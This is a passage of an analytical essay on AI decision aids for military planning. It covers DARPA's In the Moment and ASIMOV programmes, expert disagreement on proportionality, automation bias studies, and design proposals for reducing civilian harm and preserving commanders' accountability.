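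Medicine has similar disagreements. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a jury judged 50 clinical cases, each with two choices that favoured different values. In 24 of the cases, neither choice received more than 70% of the votes. Fleiss's kappa was 0.244, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Panels may not agree much more than this when the cases are chosen because values conflict.

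### In the Moment

The In the Moment programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts from such disagreement. DARPA (2022) announced it as a way to evaluate algorithms in "very difficult domains", and it began with military medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first. According to Army Technology, the programme's manager, Matt Turek, defines difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree.

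The method borrows from medical imaging, where experts outline the same region of a scan slightly differently and nobody knows the true boundary. Researchers there count an algorithm as comparable to a human if its outline falls within the spread of the experts' outlines. In the Moment applies a similar test to decisions. Researchers give trusted people hard scenarios and record the distribution of their "decision-maker attributes", then give the algorithm the same scenarios and compare its responses with that distribution.

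This test gets easier to pass as experts disagree more. For the enemy headquarters, a model that allowed 30 civilian deaths and one that allowed 200 would both pass, because both numbers fall within the middle half of the officers' answers. Yet the two models would recommend very different attacks.

The triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) uses six attributes, chosen from earlier research and interviews with triage experts: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each answer to a scenario is labelled high or low on an attribute. Researchers give a language model a target, such as high risk aversion, and check whether it picks the matching answer. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests another method with the same six attributes, each high or low. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead uses graded scores, which allow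 a profile such as "fairly cautious and very fair".

An answer in these tests is correct if it fits the target, whether or not it is a good answer. In an example from *ALIGN*, a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him, and only the model told to value moral desert treats the thief second. If a model matched an army medic who ranked wounded soldiers by merit, its answer would be correct by this standard but would break the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to justify priority in treatment.

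Graded profiles raise another difficulty. Suppose a commander's past choices average 0.6 on a scale of concern for civilians, and the software recommends the plan closest to that figure. It would choose a plan that scores 0.55 over an otherwise equal plan that scores 0.95, though the commander would surely prefer the second. The 0.6 probably reflects what earlier missions allowed, but the software would treat it as the amount of concern the commander wants.

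*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by the contractor Kitware of its own work, says that in Phase 1 the company's software aligned with human decision-makers on several attributes, beat unadjusted models and received higher trust ratings. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) lists willingness to delegate a decision among the things the evaluation would measure. This is a useful measure, but people may be most willing to delegate to a program that reproduces their prejudices.

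DARPA (2023) planned for the second phase to move from small units to mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a second phase on cybersecurity, where the values to balance are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Neither phase covers operational planning.

Some of the method would carry over. A developer could give officers pairs of plans, estimate how cautious each officer is, and test whether the software reproduces those differences on new pairs. But a commander makes far fewer decisions than a medic, and they are larger and less alike, because each depends on the enemy, the orders from above and the state of the force. A commander who seems bold may only have been obeying strict superiors. The enemy also adapts, unlike an injury, and could exploit a leaked tool that accurately predicts a commander's choices.

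Asking for priorities directly may work better than inferring them from past decisions. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that plain-language statements of priorities shifted capable models' emergency-triage decisions in the intended direction. The priorities concerned two errors, treating a patient as less urgent than he is and treating him as more urgent. A commander could set a similar priority for legal referrals. If $p$ is the chance that a plan is unlawful, $c_m$ the cost of missing an unlawful plan, and $c_f$ the cost of a needless referral, the tool should send the plan to a lawyer when

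$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 5%. The commander can set this ratio without saying how many deaths a depot is worth. However, the tool still needs a reliable estimate of $p$, which nobody has for disputed cases of proportionality.

### ASIMOV

DARPA's other programme in this area, *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), concerns autonomous weapons. It is meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to act in it. The programme does not build weapons or their algorithms. It treats adherence to the commander's intent as a key part of the work, so its standard is also partly a commander's judgement.

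DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. Arizona State University is the University of New South Wales's partner, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), and the programme was to last 24 months in two phases. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

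The 24 months would end around now, in the autumn of 2026. In January 2026, DARPA's programme page still listed no results, and the agency doesn't appear to have published any since. The closest thing to a result is the REBAR benchmark of Diller and colleagues. Kitware researchers helped to write it, so it is probably connected with ASIMOV. REBAR breaks five Pentagon principles, such as "traceable" and "governable", into 135 measurable outcomes. The test system was a simulated drone that searches for targets such as a mobile radar and reports them.

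In REBAR, "ethical difficulty" can refer to how hard it is to perceive a situation. In the published example, the difficulty of recognising vehicles depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These conditions matter morally because poor visibility may cause a drone to mistake an ambulance for a truck. But they don't make the moral choice itself harder, since a commander with a perfect view of the depot would still have to decide about the 20 civilians.

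The scoring also has odd effects. A test's difficulty is that of its easiest factor, so recognising a vehicle through the thickest fog at noon rates 10 out of 100. A system's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passed, with a separate confidence figure for the share passed. In a worked example, a system passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to 67%. Its average over the two runs is 40 with 83% confidence. If it had passed every test on both runs, it would have scored 30 with 100% confidence, so a buyer who compared only scores would prefer the system that failed a test.

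For a planning aid, how much experts disagree might be a better measure of ethical difficulty than the fog of war. By this measure, a case is easy if 95 of 100 officers agree on it and hard if they split 50 to 50.

### The argument from disagreement

The experiments on proportionality suggest an argument against calibrating planning software to experts at all:

1. A calibrated model can be no better than the judgements it copies.
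2. Judgements can serve as a standard only if the experts who make them largely agree.
3. Experts don't largely agree on how much civilian harm is proportionate.
4. Nothing else, such as later outcomes or court rulings, shows which experts are right.
5. Therefore nobody should rely on a model calibrated to experts for judgements of proportionality.

A model can be better than the individuals it copies when their errors are random. If each officer's limit is a shared view plus a random error with a standard deviation of 40 deaths, averaging the limits of 25 officers reduces that standard deviation to 8. But the gap between American and Israeli officers looks more like a difference in values, which averaging can't remove.

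The demand for agreement is too strong as a general rule. It doesn't apply to a tool that copies one commander, who can be consistent even when everyone else disagrees. It also overlooks extreme cases. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out that experts agree when the expected harm is very small or very large compared with the military value, and suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only very large relative harm in mind when they wrote "excessive". A model could learn to flag those attacks. But they also say that most attacks fall between the extremes, so such a model wouldn't help with most of a staff's work.

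How far experts disagree is an empirical question that two thinly described targets can't settle. Kremnitzer suggests stating the military advantage in lives saved where possible, and asking what losses among one's own civilians would seem acceptable if the enemy gained a similar advantage. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers' answers would converge under those instructions. If they converged, the case for calibration would be much stronger.

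The claim that there is no other standard is harder to answer. Amichai Cohen, the other legal scholar who replies to the study, says that international courts have never convicted anyone solely because civilian harm was excessive. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also neglected precautions they should have taken. He concludes that the rule protects civilians mainly through procedure: gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm, warning residents, leaving the decision to whoever knows most, and investigating afterwards. Software can check much of this without a coefficient. It can report that the estimate of who lives near the depot is three weeks old, or that the staff never considered striking at night.

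Another reply accepts most of the argument but would have the tool show how a panel's answers are distributed instead of a single score. For a strike on the headquarters that would kill 100 civilians, the tool could report that between a quarter and a half of the surveyed officers who named a limit would allow it. This statement about the panel would be true however much the officers disagreed. Showing the distribution also suits the legal standard, which permits a range of decisions.

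The display would still depend on whom the developer surveyed. The American officers' median for the headquarters works out at about 175, so more than half of them would allow those 100 deaths. It follows that fewer than half of the Israelis would, although the same law applies to both armies. A commander who sees a wide range can also choose whichever end is convenient and cite the officers who agree. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a default for doubtful cases, under which a state would hold back unless its existence was at stake. They acknowledge that holding back can also lead to deaths.

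A range of officers' judgements can't rank 300 draft plans, and a commander will never read 300 distributions. The software could drop the plans that nearly every officer on the panel would reject and mark those that nearly all would accept. It would then have to choose which disputed plans to show. It might reasonably pick ones that differ in how many officers object, so that the commander sees at least one plan that few would reject.

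## What changes when options arrive ready-made

One respondent to the REV survey reported that they could "often" identify "much better options" than the two on offer. The survey had no place for these, and respondents had to answer "neither" whether they thought both choices were wrong or both were fine. In the border scenario, Green's only choices are to storm a village that Purple troops have seized or bomb a base across the border, but a real commander could do at least five other things.

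| What the commander does | In the border scenario | What the REV model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the list | Refuses to accept 700 civilian casualties or a risk of nuclear war for one village | A test of whether the better option is good enough |
| Redefines the mission | Asks the government whether Purple's troops must leave now, or whether stopping their advance would do | A goal that anyone can change |
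| Asks for an option that avoids the dilemma | Has the staff plan to surround the village and negotiate the inhabitants' release | A way to produce new plans |
| Doubts the estimates | Asks why both plans are "certain" to work and who counted the civilians | Any record of how sure the estimates are |
| Answers for the result | Explains the decision to superiors, to the troops and perhaps to a court | Anyone who can be held to account |

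Better software could supply some of what is missing. A program can rerun a comparison with different casualty figures, and a planner that generates options can produce more of them. The REV team suggested letting respondents in a later study build their own courses of action. But no program can be held accountable for the result, and a tool that fixes one problem may make another worse. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn against assuming from the word "support" that these systems strengthen the human role, since in many cases they appear to diminish it.

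### Wider lists and hidden exclusions

The best argument for automated planning, from a civilian's point of view, is that it can find a way to achieve the military objective without endangering civilians. Suppose one in ten workable plans for destroying a command post avoids shelling the town around it. A staff with time to draft three plans has a 27% chance of including one ($1 - 0.9^3$). Software that drafts 30 varied plans has a 96% chance.

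This could also help a force obey the law, which requires it to take all feasible precautions against civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In its observations on the report, the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision aids may help commanders assess all the available information, as they must. In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a US Naval War College paper, Robinson proposes software that would flag a conflict between a plan and the force's stated values before operations begin, when the staff can still move a strike from noon to three in the morning without disrupting much else.

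The benefit of drafting many plans is lost if the software drops the less harmful ones before anyone sees them. Suppose it ranks its 30 drafts by their chance of success and shows the commander the top three. If the plans that avoid shelling the town rank 9th, 14th and 22nd, all three plans the commander sees involve shelling it. The commander may reasonably conclude that the staff looked for a workable night raid and found none, even though no officer considered and rejected one.

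Running several programs in sequence can discard far more options than running one. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the US Air Force wants its experimental planning tools to become "microservices" that plug into a larger command system, and that developers could build others for the remaining steps of planning. If five such components each discard half the options they receive, 320 drafts become ten. Holland Michel warns that merging many steps into one output could leave the human able only to approve or reject a proposed plan. The user then has to judge the whole chain at once, which gets harder with every step the system automates.

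This argument is based on how the software works and doesn't establish how commanders would react. To test that, researchers could give two groups of officers the same mission and the same three plans, tell only one group that the software had discarded 27 others, and count how many officers in each group asked for a fourth plan.

### Near-equal scores for very different plans

Even when a commander sees a low-harm plan, a total score can hide how much less harm it would do. In the earlier example with four plans and weights that emphasized civilian harm, plans A, D and C scored 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A commander who saw only those totals would think the choice between them hardly mattered. But A was expected to kill 40 civilians, D 12 and C 15. A's better chance of success outweighed the extra deaths in the scoring, a trade-off the commander might have rejected if the screen had shown it.

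*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) warns planners against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws on Clausewitz and military history rather than on an experiment. The South Korean planning system proposed by Park and colleagues would recommend a single "optimal" plan, though they want its interface to explain how it predicted each outcome and in which phase of the operation an advantage arose. Those explanations would help an officer find a doubtful casualty estimate, but officers who disagreed about how many civilian deaths a higher chance of success can justify would also need to see how the system weights the two.

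### Anchoring, automation bias and algorithm aversion

The order in which a commander sees the options may also matter because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. If the first plan on the screen uses artillery, the staff may debate how much to use and never consider doing without it.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers some relevant evidence from a civilian task in which participants predicted sale prices with an AI model's help. The researchers measured anchoring as the gap between the participant's final prediction and the model's, divided by the true price. Participants tended to stay closer to the model when they also saw a standard SHAP explanation, which shows how much each input raised or lowered the model's prediction. Showing a modified explanation together with the standard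 one didn't have this effect. Staying close to a good model is sensible, however, and a price prediction can eventually be checked against the true price, while a choice between two lawful plans has no comparable right answer.

The more familiar worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Three experiments with military participants found much less automation bias, or none.

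Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly chosen to be right or wrong and supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After allowing for differences such as knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that when the algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

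The comparison between the public and the cadets is imperfect. The public sample took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%, while the cadets got 77%. Although the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the public had good reason to take advice on a task they could barely do.

Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They count correct advice as rejected in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures are probably too high. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm, and half of the rounds were easy enough to be counted, so about 524 of the cadets' 2,360 answers should come from easy rounds with an algorithm's advice. The reported total is 516. The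 advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those rounds, so the total seems to include rounds in which the advice matched it. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would be counted as having rejected correct advice.

An Australian experiment used decisions with higher stakes. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers each watch 12 short clips as if operating a remote gun that protected a patrol. The trainees were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera. Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels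 significantly affected whether trainees made the decision that the law and the rules of engagement required.

Dobos and colleagues say they told the trainees the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The sample was also small. In one set of clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but within the margin of error, they could have raised the odds of a right decision by about half or lowered them by about a third, relative to the average clip.

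The trainees didn't do well when they relied on their own eyes, either. If the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, they imply that in the sharper version of those clips, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, so they usually shot the man with the camera. Correct labels apparently didn't help, even though there was a great deal of room for improvement.

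The largest experimental study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow a machine's advice, especially where collateral damage was high. It also says that explanations of the software's output reduced this aversion. An officer's distrust may save civilian lives when the software recommends a strike, but it may lead to more deaths when the software warns that the building is full.

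All three experiments concern identifying or attacking targets, not choosing between courses of action. An officer can look at a wing or a camera, but can't tell by looking at a simulation's forecast of 12 civilian deaths that the figure should be 60. Planners could therefore depend on software more than these participants did. They may also be more likely to miss a planning tool's errors after it has been accurate for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

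### Tempo and review in the war with Iran

Reports from the 2026 American and Israeli war against Iran provide some evidence that software can get information to commanders faster. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from sensors and other sources to help staffs identify targets, and senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. American forces attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

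These reports are about finding and processing targets, which is a different task from drafting and comparing plans. They don't establish how long anyone reviewed a target, how often a reviewer objected, or whether software was responsible for any particular strike. Kahn and colleagues say that initial reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to decide on strikes were probably incorrect.

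The reports do show how much review time a faster process would require. If a headquarters processes a thousand targets in a day and somebody spends ten minutes on each, the review takes 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Yet the software is attractive partly because it needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Most of those 2,000 probably never questioned a target, but a much smaller team has fewer people who might.

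Reviewing targets one at a time cannot settle whether a higher rate of attack is worth the additional civilian deaths. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a legal commentator separates the effect of decision aids on how people respond to recommendations from their effect on the scale and speed of lawful attacks. Suppose every attack is lawful and is expected to kill one civilian on average. A force that goes from 20 attacks a day to 200 will kill ten times as many civilians a day, even if every reviewer does the job perfectly. The higher rate might also shorten the war. The staff has to weigh that possibility against the deaths when it plans the course of action, because that is when it decides how many attacks it needs.

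Slower decisions can help too. The ICRC, citing US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, supports "tactical patience", which means waiting for a clearer picture before acting. Planners usually have more time to wait than forces attacking a moving target. A headquarters that saves six hours by drafting plans automatically could use two of them to check who lives near the command post.

### The loss of practised judgement

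Some critics think these tools could do harm even if they improved every decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, base their case on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by practice. Officers who repeatedly defer to software, especially under time pressure, acquire the habit of deferring instead, they argue, and so get worse at judging plans even if the software's plans are better than their own.

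Ringquist and Thompson don't oppose such software, and think an officer who routinely ignored useful tools might lack prudence. Dobos and colleagues call the same danger "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They add that service members will sooner or later face a problem on which the software gives no guidance or bad guidance, and that veterans need their moral judgement in civilian life too. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar case about Clausewitz's *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. All of them argue from philosophy and military theory, and none measures whether officers who use planning software lose skill.

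Part of the argument is about results, and a simple calculation shows what it depends on. Suppose plans made with the software kill 6 civilians on average. A practised commander working without it would kill 10, and a commander who has lost the habit of planning would kill 20. If the software is unavailable for a share $f$ of decisions, relying on it saves lives overall as long as

$$6(1-f) + 20f < 10$$

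which means that $f$ has to be below about 29%. Most software is available more often than that. But $f$ should also include the cases in which the software works normally and recommends a bad plan that a practised commander would have caught. Those cases are hard to count. They are also likely to cluster in situations unlike anything in the software's data, such as the opening days of a new war, when the numbers of deaths may be far above average.

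Ringquist and Thompson think no such calculation could settle the matter, because they also value the commander's judgement for its own sake. They hold that a technically sound decision can still bypass the deliberation that makes it the commander's own moral act. People in the town might reply that they would rather have the plan that kills 6 of them than the one that kills 10, regardless of the effect on the commander's character. That reply is strong where the software really is better, but it is compatible with Ringquist and Thompson's recommendation that officers who train with AI also train against relying on it too much. A staff could, for example, plan every fifth exercise without it.

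How much moral practice officers get also depends on how they use the time they save. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that "in a perfect world" software would take over technical detail and leave people more time for strategic choices and compliance with the law. Officers would get more moral practice than before if they used the time once spent calculating fuel loads to debate civilian harm, but less if they used it to approve more plans.

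### Who answers for a recommended plan

Using software doesn't relieve a commander of legal responsibility. The ICRC holds that humans must decide whether expected civilian harm is excessive, and that responsibility for that decision rests with individuals and their commanders, not a program. Ringquist and Thompson extend moral responsibility to designers. They argue that someone who builds a model to decide which track a runaway trolley takes can't escape blame by saying they "only" designed the model.

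People who follow a machine's advice may still feel less responsible for a bad outcome and less guilty about it, an effect Dobos and colleagues describe as "moral buffering". An article from West Point's Modern War Institute warns of a force in which "no one fully claims accountability when AI is wrong".

Hidden exclusions also make it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose the commander approves shelling the command post because the software never displayed the night raid, a feasible plan that would have spared the residents. A commander's legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time, and the commander didn't know about the raid. The officer who told the software to rank plans by their chance of success had done so months earlier and had never heard of this town. The programmer only built what the officer asked for. All three have a partial excuse for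 the harm to the residents.

A commander who could have found the raid by pressing a button has a weak excuse for missing it, so designers can strengthen accountability by providing the button. Someone with the authority to answer for the rule that ranks the options should also have to approve it. American policy doesn't clearly assign that task. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not software that presents commanders with ranked courses of action.

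### Showing what the software excluded

A list of excluded plans is useful only if a busy commander can read it. For the 27 plans that never reached the screen, the software could report that 12 broke the rules of engagement, 4 needed more fuel than the force had, and 11 merely ranked below third. The commander can leave the unlawful plans alone, ask a higher headquarters about a restriction that seems mistaken, and search the 11 for one that avoids the town. That takes minutes and lets the commander consider the excluded night raid.

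The reasons could mislead, however. In the price experiment, a standard explanation moved people's answers closer to the model's, and in *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made personnel less averse to the software. Neither effect is an improvement unless people accept good advice more often than bad. A test of this remedy should therefore include some plans that the software has excluded for a wrong reason, for example because it lists a standing bridge as destroyed, and count how many officers notice the error.

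### Recording the commander's view first

Another proposal is that commanders write down their own judgement before they see the software's. In the West Point experiment, every participant identified the aircraft before getting advice, and the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show that the order made the difference. Committing to an answer may also make people stick with a wrong one when the advice is right.

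When planning, a commander would probably do better to record limits than a favourite plan before any options exist. The commander could write that the force should not shell the town unless a raid is impossible, and that the staff must personally explain any plan expected to kill more than ten civilians. If the software then offers three plans that shell the town, the mismatch is obvious. Much of this could go into the planning guidance that commanders already issue.

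Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want similar records for a different purpose. They propose "narrative audits", which would turn a commander's reasoning into an accountable record, along with command records that log possible bias. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *AI for Military Decision Making* that a responsible-AI officer in each unit document the system's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. An army could use such records to find out how often its commanders overrule the software and whether they are right to. But commanders who expect investigators to read the records may write what is safest for themselves.

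### Ranges instead of scores

Ranges are meant to stop a commander from treating an estimate as a fact. If the software predicts 8 civilian deaths for one plan and 40 for another, the choice looks easy and nobody has a reason to look further. If it predicts 2 to 45 for the first and 30 to 50 for the second, the staff has a reason to find out what could push the first plan to 45. The cause might be a school used only on weekdays, in which case the commander could attack on a Sunday.

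A range reflects only the uncertainty that someone put into the model. If all ten thousand runs of a simulation assume that the residents have left, the software could report a range of 0 to 3 deaths for a town that is still full. The display should therefore list the few assumptions that would change the result most if they were wrong. Even when the range is accurate, the commander still has to make the moral trade-off.

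### An assistant that criticises

Under the remaining proposal, people write the plan and the software looks for faults in it. One American brigade has used a language model in roughly this way, according to another article from the Modern War Institute. The brigade's executive officer had the model generate awkward questions about the plan and took them to a staff meeting. One question was what would happen to the supporting fire if the main force broke through thirty minutes early. The article calls the model "a staff coach, not a staff commander". The brigade kept AI in the background when it developed courses of action.

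Those questions were tactical, but a staff could ask for ethical ones in the same way. For example, the questions could cover who lives within 200 metres of the aiming point, when anyone last checked, and which option the staff would choose if the residents were its own citizens. The officers would still have to find the answers and repair the plan themselves, so this method should preserve more of the practice that Ringquist and Thompson want to protect.

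Robinson's more ambitious "Ethical Assistant" would compare the near-term and long-term effects of each course of action with the values a state professes, flag inconsistencies, and keep checking once the operation had begun. Robinson illustrates the need for it with a fictional incident in 2031. The crew of an American destroyer mistakes a fishing fleet for an attack and turns on the ship's automated defences, which sink 37 boats and kill 753 people. An assistant might have warned planners beforehand about sending a single ship with such defences into crowded fishing waters. It may not have helped on the night, because the ship had lost contact with its drones and the software would have had the same poor information as the captain. Robinson also wants the assistant to recommend alternatives as the technology improves, which would bring back the risk of anchoring.

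The main danger with a critic is that a staff may treat a lack of objections as approval. Suppose a staff working alone catches 60% of the serious problems in its plans. If it adds a critic that independently catches 80% and stays just as careful, the two together miss only 8%. If the staff relaxes and catches only 10% itself, they miss 18%, which is still better than having no critic. But with a critic that catches only 40%, the relaxed staff misses 54%, more than the 40% it would have missed alone. If the staff relaxes this much, the critic has to catch more than about 56% of the problems to improve on the staff working alone.

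The West Point study measured how often people acted on wrong advice. A critic would instead tend to cause failures to act when it gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't detect such failures, so the result isn't reassuring here.

Researchers could measure these effects. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model assistant that analyses courses of action, so a controlled comparison seems feasible. One group of staffs could plan a set of missions with a program that recommends options, another with a program that only criticises, and a third with neither. The missions should contain hidden problems, such as a clinic missing from the map, and the software should miss some of them. The researchers could then compare the expected civilian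 harm of the final plans, how many problems each group found, and how often a staff proposed an option of its own.
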